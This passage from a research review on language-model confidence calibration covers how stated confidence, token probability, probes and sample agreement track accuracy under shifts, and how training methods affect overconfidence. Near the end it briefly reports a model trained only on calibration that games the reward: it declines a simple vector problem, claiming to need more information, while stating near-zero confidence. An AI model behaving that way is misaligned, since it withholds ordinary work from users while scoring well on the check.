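Measured calibration also depends on how token probability is defined. For example, a model might assign 10% to the letter B as its first token, 5% to the other valid letters combined, and 85% to words such as "The". The raw probability of B is 10%, but its share of the probability given to valid letters is 67%. Across five benchmarks, switching between these definitions changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.149. In the most extreme case, ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066 without any change to the model's answers.

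A scoring error can also look like overconfidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to reason before answering school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Their scoring program read only the first character of each reply, so it marked a correct reply that began "The answer is" as wrong. Average accuracy appeared to be 14.2%, compared with 79.6% under the other prompts. When they had each model finish its existing reasoning with a single letter, accuracy was 80.8%. Comparing confidence with the faulty score would have added more than 60 percentage points to the models' apparent overconfidence.

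### The same reasoning after irrelevant text

Confidence can also change when the problem and the reasoning stay the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) studied models that had to solve a problem after reading unrelated material. This is a covariate shift, since the extra text changes the input but not the correct answer.

When 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded each olympiad problem, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and its average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b and by only 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

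Rodionov and colleagues studied confidence using another model, Qwen3-32B, and problems from MATH-500. They took its reasoning on each problem, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rate its partial solution with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the request with the same reasoning but different text before the problem. The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain".

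| Where the reasoning came from | Rated with the problem alone | With 128 extra tokens | With 16,000 extra tokens | After an unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after a long text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Problem after a conversation | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Each row contains the same reasoning throughout, so the extra text alone made the model more likely to choose the top rating. The extra text had the same effect when the researchers cut the reasoning in half. With 16,000 extra tokens, the share of top ratings rose from 38.0% to 57.8% for halved reasoning that had been written with the problem alone.

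The change in confidence is smaller than these percentages suggest. The model typically chose between "Highly likely" (80 to 90%) and "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). If those phrases mean 85% and 95%, the increase from 62.0% to 90.4% in the table raises mean confidence by less than 3 points. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model typically chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, a difference few users would notice.

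The ratings show that confidence rose in only one model, under a condition that tends to lower accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the correctness of the answers, so we can't tell from them how well calibrated the model was.

Self-checking changed much more. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue it for 64 tokens. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when given the problem alone and in 46% when given 16,000 extra tokens. The share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "But" fell from 46% to 20%.

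After a long text, the model's reasoning up to its first possible answer was only 12% shorter, but its reasoning after that was 36% shorter. Most of the lost reasoning therefore came from the stage when the model might have caught a mistake.

### Misspelled questions

An overconfident model's confidence can still be useful if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, tested whether they do by swapping characters in grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They compared results on the same 400 problems with and without the misspellings, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer.

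Two of the models were autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another, as most chatbots do. The other two were diffusion models, which start with hidden positions and fill them in over several rounds.

When problems contained misspellings, the accuracy of LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its mean confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.428 to 0.610. The model was already very overconfident on correctly spelled problems, and the misspellings widened the gap between its confidence and accuracy by lowering its accuracy.

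The table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Type | AUROC, original spelling | AUROC, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |

The autoregressive models' confidence still ranked answers better than chance (0.5), which is evidence that it remains informative when accuracy falls. Qwen's ranking hardly changed. But the remaining signal was weak. LLaMA 3 was also badly calibrated on the misspelled problems, with an accuracy of 31.5% and an ECE of 0.576. Its confidence was somewhat useful for choosing which answers to check first, but not for estimating how many were right.

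Yadav and colleagues conclude that misspellings harm ranking more in diffusion models, but their figures do not support this. LLaMA 3's AUROC fell by 0.113, more than LLaDA's, which fell by 0.089. On average, the diffusion models ranked answers worse than the autoregressive models in both conditions, but the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.068 without misspellings to 0.063 with them. With 400 problems, an AUROC near 0.6 also has a margin of error of about 0.06, so even the difference between Qwen and LLaDA on misspelled problems could be due to chance.

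Counting only very confident errors would have made the difference between the model types look very large. On misspelled problems, LLaDA was more than 95% confident in 99.2% of its errors, compared with 2.2% for LLaMA 3. Rescaling LLaDA's confidence reduced the 99.2% to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked by confidence, so its AUROC stayed at 0.575.

Sample agreement worked much better than token probability on these problems. Comparing LLaDA's answer with one extra answer gave an AUROC of 0.711, and comparing it with ten gave an AUROC of 0.842 and an ECE of 0.117. These figures cover only misspelled problems, so they do not show whether agreement fell as much as accuracy did.

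### Wrong answers to the Alice puzzle

Agreement among a model's answers is less useful when the model keeps making the same mistake. Nezhurina and colleagues recorded the answers from 60 attempts at each version of a puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, the answer is five, but the models most often answered four. Even GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, did this, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

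If Alice has one sister and four brothers, each brother has two sisters. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave this answer most often. Across repeated trials, the stronger models mostly gave either the right number or one less, and which was more common depended on the version of the puzzle. A model's repeated answers can therefore agree closely whether it is usually right or usually wrong on that version. Nezhurina and colleagues did not design the repeated trials to measure confidence.

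The paper also reports "strong overconfidence" in wrong answers. The main text supports this with quotations and does not compare average confidence with accuracy. Claude 3 Opus wrote that its "logic holds up", and Command R+ called a wrong solution "clear and unambiguous". Some prompts included instructions to double-check the work or state a confidence level, which encouraged such remarks. The quotations do not show how confident the models sounded when they were right, so they provide no evidence about whether confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

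When Nezhurina and colleagues encouraged models to look for mistakes, the models readily agreed but usually failed to find them. Models could therefore sound sure of an answer and still be immediately willing to revise it. The abstract of their 2026 version reports overconfidence only in conventional models.

### Confidence before and after restructuring

None of these experiments measured confidence on the same problem before and after restructuring. They changed other things:

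| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Evidence about confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, LifeEval | Margin, sex and age reached | Type of question | Stated confidence |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Benchmark and prompt | Models | Stated confidence and token probability |
| Rodionov and colleagues | Text before the problem | Problem and partial reasoning | Stated confidence |
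| Yadav and colleagues | Spelling | Underlying problem | Token probability and sample agreement |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | Numbers in the puzzle | Solution method | Repeated answers and tone |

LifeEval comes closest to testing constraint refinement, and the misspelled problems provide matched pairs under covariate shift. Neither change makes a familiar method wrong. Any estimate of what might happen when a change does make a familiar method wrong depends on assuming that confidence would respond as it did in LifeEval.

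GPT-4o's accuracy in *MATH-Perturb* was almost 28 points lower on the hard edits than on the original problems. In LifeEval, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by about 4 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. At the same rate, its confidence would fall by 11 points on the hard edits, and its overconfidence would grow by about 17. The actual increase in overconfidence could be larger, because the difficulty of a hard edit is not obvious from the problem, unlike that of a narrower margin in LifeEval. It could be smaller if the model got stuck while working and lowered its confidence as a result.

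## Why confidence can stay high, and which other signals reveal errors

Several things could keep a model's stated confidence high after its accuracy falls. A wrong solution may look as sound as a right one. The model may state a number without using its internal information about its accuracy, or it may rate an answer more highly because the answer is presented as its own. Training may also have rewarded right answers without penalizing misplaced certainty. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations on ordinary questions, so the results explain general overconfidence better than what happens when a familiar method stops working.

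### Coherent solutions to the wrong problem

When a model reuses a familiar method on an edited problem, its solution may contain no visible flaw. In the round-table problem, every step of the calculation that gives 1/12 is correct for the original version, so checking the steps for contradictions or arithmetic mistakes would find nothing. The error only appears when someone compares the method with the new condition about the order of the presenters. A model that based its confidence mainly on how coherent its solution was would stay confident here, although it might be less confident after a muddled calculation.

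This explanation is still a hypothesis, with only indirect support. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the Apple model that app developers can run on a user's device, which has about 3 billion parameters. The audit collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 2,161 were wrong. A classifier using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

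The wrong answers therefore looked much like the right ones, but this doesn't show that their appearance determined the model's confidence. The model stated about 99% confidence for nearly everything, and the answers were too short to show a misapplied method. Coherence cannot be the only influence on confidence, since irrelevant text raised Qwen3-32B's ratings of identical reasoning.

A direct test would be to ask a model to rate three solutions to the same edited problem: a correct one, a fluent one that uses the old method, and one that contradicts itself. If coherence drives confidence, the model should rate the old-method solution about as highly as the correct one and give a low rating only to the contradictory one.

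### Internal information about accuracy

A model may contain information about its chance of being right without using it when it states its confidence. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers or formulas trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained linear probes on three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would solve a question in 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model would state when the prompt asked for a rating without a solution.

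Each probe multiplies the numbers in a hidden state by a set of weights, which defines a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for calibrated statements but doesn't use it when it writes its confidence as a number.

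The cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with a cosine of 0 can also give identical readings, for example when each reads only one number in the hidden state, and the two numbers are different but always rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for stated confidence with a set of ten for accuracy and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they defined each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached 0.26. Stated confidence may therefore overlap somewhat with the information about accuracy.

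When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the same method gave a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could interfere. The instruction to solve the problem may still have changed the hidden states.

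Miao and Ungar steered the model by adding a direction to its hidden states while it stated its confidence. They found the direction by comparing hidden states from prompts that led to high confidence ratings with those from prompts that led to low ones. Depending on how much of it they added, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on MATH ranged from 18% to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each question and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

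The experiment shows that the direction controls the confidence number a model states, and that the model's hidden states contain a useful estimate of its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about why stated confidence is normally wrong, because making the stated number match any good estimate would improve calibration. A developer could get the same benefit by displaying the probe's estimate beside the answer. The calibration test also used only MATH, so it doesn't show whether the estimate stays accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

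### Answers that appear as the model's own

Chat systems label each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether this label affects a model's confidence in an answer. The researchers used six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They gave each model a question with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so the answer in the assistant's turn was often one the model would not have chosen.

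The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were, averaged over the six models, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| How the model gave its confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

With the phrases, the effect was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B. The answers were identical in both conditions, so their content cannot explain the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which requires no further training.

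The improvement in ECE is less impressive than it seems, because three of every four answers in the test were wrong by design. A model that states 90% confidence in every option would be overconfident by 65 points, since only 25% are right. If moving the answers to the user's turn lowered every rating to 64%, overconfidence would fall to 39 points, but the ratings still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

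The comparison also cannot show whether models favour their own answers or distrust users' answers. A third version that attributed the answer to a textbook would help separate these two explanations.

A model's preference for its own answers could explain why it is overconfident without explaining why its confidence hardly falls after a shift. If this preference adds 20 points to confidence both before and after the shift, confidence can still fall as much as accuracy does. The preference could hide a fall only if it pushed confidence close to 100% in both cases, or if it raised confidence more on unfamiliar problems.

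### Training that rewards right answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the argument that training leads models to give an answer, even a wrong one, instead of admitting that they don't know. For example, if a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. The score also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so the rule doesn't directly reward stating low confidence.

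Comparing models before and after they are trained to follow instructions supports a link between this training and overconfidence. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability by 0.131. Putting the questions in chat format added only another 0.027 to the ECE.

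In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. On eight sets of maths questions, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly, from 0.344 to 0.315. On eight sets from other areas, such as trivia and reading comprehension, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9%, and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. Lower accuracy accounts for only about a third of that rise. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, stated confidence must also have increased by about 3 points.

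In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of this pattern. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with numerical answers. Rewarding only right answers raised the larger model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, from 54.0% to 59.9%. The model's ECE also rose, from 0.248 to 0.400, even though higher accuracy should have reduced overconfidence.

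The results suggest that this model's stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and that sum was about 99% or higher on all four tests.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 83.3% | 0.162 | 99.5% |
| GPQA, science | 59.9% | 0.400 | 99.9% |
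| TriviaQA, trivia | 57.4% | 0.418 | 99.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 5.1% | 0.942 | 99.3% |

Accuracy fell by 78 points between the maths questions and SimpleQA, while confidence apparently stayed the same.

Researchers can test this explanation by adding calibration to the reward. One method, RLCR, gives an answer with stated confidence $c$ the reward

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.54 if the model states 95% and 0.24 if it states 40%, the best possible value.

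This reward can work only if the model sometimes states lower values. Wang and colleagues found that three models stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They show that each training step changes the model's preference for a confidence value $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that value, $u_i$ is the value's average reward for calibration, and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all values. In the 40% example, suppose the model states 95% in 99 of 100 answers and 40% in the other. The result for 40% is about 0.003. If it stated the two values equally often, the result would be about 0.076, or 25 times as much. A better value therefore gains very slowly if the model rarely tries it.

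Wang and colleagues used a method they call CalibSFT to broaden the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on its own answers with new confidence labels. Each label is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, right answers get a label of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. They included equal numbers of answers with each label, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in right answers.

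The table shows the results on subjects other than maths.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made confidence slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Following it with RLCR improved both ECE and ranking. This is good evidence that the choice of reward contributes to overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects. But an ECE of 0.182 is still large, so changing the reward did not remove the problem.

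### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe could warn of an error that stated confidence does not reveal, if the probe still works when the task changes. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this in *Legible Failures* with artificial memory questions. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, followed by random text and a question about which action word went with one of the nouns. The pairs changed every time, so a model could not answer from knowledge acquired in training.

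When a model gave the wrong action, a probe of its hidden states recovered the right one about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. The models therefore sometimes retained the right answer even when they gave a wrong one.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning of possible error. Their score is the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if its answer differs from the model's. If a probe is 80% confident in "carry" and the model answers "fold", the score is −0.8. Across 16 models, this score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, defined as the gap between its two leading options. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement. The spread of the model's own probabilities, which can be measured without a probe, did almost as well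 as the disagreement score.

They then froze the probes of six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount. The disagreement score beat the models' confidence in every case, by an average of 0.100, slightly less than its average advantage of 0.120 under the original conditions. When they made two changes at once, the score did worse than confidence for one of the six models.

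These are all covariate shifts that don't change how to find the answer. The probes did much worse when a later instruction replaced one of the pairs. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors was then close to chance, and a probe can't detect an outdated answer if it can't recover the new one.

Probes can also fail when the subject changes. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on maths questions to estimate the chance that Qwen2.5-7B would answer correctly. The table compares the probe's estimates with the model's stated confidence.

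| Subject | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Factual questions | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The probe was much better than stated confidence on maths but much worse calibrated on code. Its calibration error on code was 0.71, mostly from underconfidence. The model got 77% of the code problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.23 of that error. The probe must have given very low estimates for many programs that worked.

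On factual questions, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence but ranked answers only slightly better. It may have learned features of difficult maths questions that are poor guides to difficulty elsewhere. The two studies' different results are compatible because changing the words in a memory question is a much smaller shift than going from maths to programming. Li and colleagues also used their probe to estimate the chance of success without comparing two answers.

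### Agreement between repeated answers

Agreement between repeated answers can be measured without access to a model's hidden states. Pandey and colleagues had Apple's model answer each question five times and measured how often the answers matched. On trivia questions, agreement separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. On grade-school maths, the figures were 0.789 and 0.519. The model stated about 99% confidence almost every time, so those scores could hardly rank the answers.

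They also used agreement to decide which answers to keep. On 103 factual questions, accuracy rose from 42.7% for all answers to 82.8% for those that passed the agreement threshold. Only 28.2% of the answers (about 29) passed, and five of those were wrong.

Agreement among a model's answers doesn't reveal an error when the model repeats the same mistake. For example, a model asked five times for 27 + 62 in base 9 might give the same wrong answer each time, when the right answer is 100.

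| What happens | Five answers | Highest share that match | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless mistake | 100, 100, 110, 100, 100 | 80% | Right |
| A different mistake each time | 88, 110, 101, 80, 10 | 20% | None |
| Base 10 every time | 89, 89, 89, 89, 89 | 100% | Wrong |

Agreement between samples reveals the scattered mistakes, but it is highest when the model repeatedly uses base 10. More samples wouldn't reveal this error, because they would contain it too.

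A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right. If wrong answers almost never coincide, two answers match with a probability of about $p^2$. If every wrong answer is the same, the probability is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.82 when $p$ is 0.9 and also when $p$ is 0.1, so a model that is nearly always right and one that nearly always makes the same mistake are equally consistent in their answers. After a hard perturbation, the old method may produce the same mistake repeatedly, but it doesn't always, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's varied answers to the round-table problem show.

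Agreement held up somewhat better than the probe across subjects. Li and colleagues found that majority voting had an AUROC of 0.80 on maths, 0.69 on code and 0.75 on factual questions. Majority voting needs no training on examples from a particular subject, but it used about 9,500 tokens per maths question, compared with 10 for a model they had trained to state a calibrated confidence before answering.

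### How far calibration training transfers

Training a model's calibration on one subject can improve it on others. Finlay and colleagues trained their models only on maths problems with numerical answers. The models learned to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compared the first with the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that answer was right.

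The table shows the later confidence for the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Test | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

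Calibration improved on every test, so the training taught the model more than how to rate maths answers. On GPQA, however, ECE fell by more than three quarters while AUROC hardly changed. The model's confidence matched its overall success rate much more closely, but was hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For the larger model, AUROC on GPQA did improve, from 0.626 to 0.731.

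The improvement in calibration only partly transferred to SimpleQA. The larger model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.887 to 0.399. If most of the remaining calibration error was overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was still close to 45%.

Matching each confidence to a suitable target mattered most on unfamiliar subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the smaller model's calibration improved slightly on maths, to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529. Testing calibration only on the training subject would have missed this difference.

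Li and colleagues also trained on maths alone, with confidence stated before the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions, but only from 0.22 to 0.16 on code.

Rewarding only calibration can lead a model to avoid answering. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues first trained a model for accuracy and then rewarded only its calibration, and its replies became much shorter. Given a simple vector problem, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more information. This reply is almost perfectly calibrated because the stated confidence is close to zero and the model doesn't answer the problem.

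These methods need questions with known answers, which may not exist after a task changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between answers instead. Its method, BASC, generates two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and records whether they match. A match is weak evidence about any one question, but over many questions the matches show how often answers with a given confidence score agree with another attempt. BASC adjusts the scores accordingly, and the model then needs to generate only one answer to each new question.

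Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the adjusted confidence approaches the true rate of agreement. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a shift that occurs afterwards. A company could collect new questions after the shift and repeat the process without knowing the right answers, but the guarantee would still concern agreement. For confidence $c$, agreement $s$ and accuracy $a$ among answers with that confidence, Zollo and colleagues give the relationship

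$$|a-c| \le |s-c| + |a-s|$$

BASC reduces $|s-c|$, the difference between agreement and confidence, but it cannot reduce $|a-s|$, the difference between accuracy and agreement. If a model answers every base-9 sum in base 10, and every sum has a column that adds up to nine or more, agreement $s$ is 1 and accuracy $a$ is 0. BASC would learn to assign 100% confidence to answers that are always wrong.
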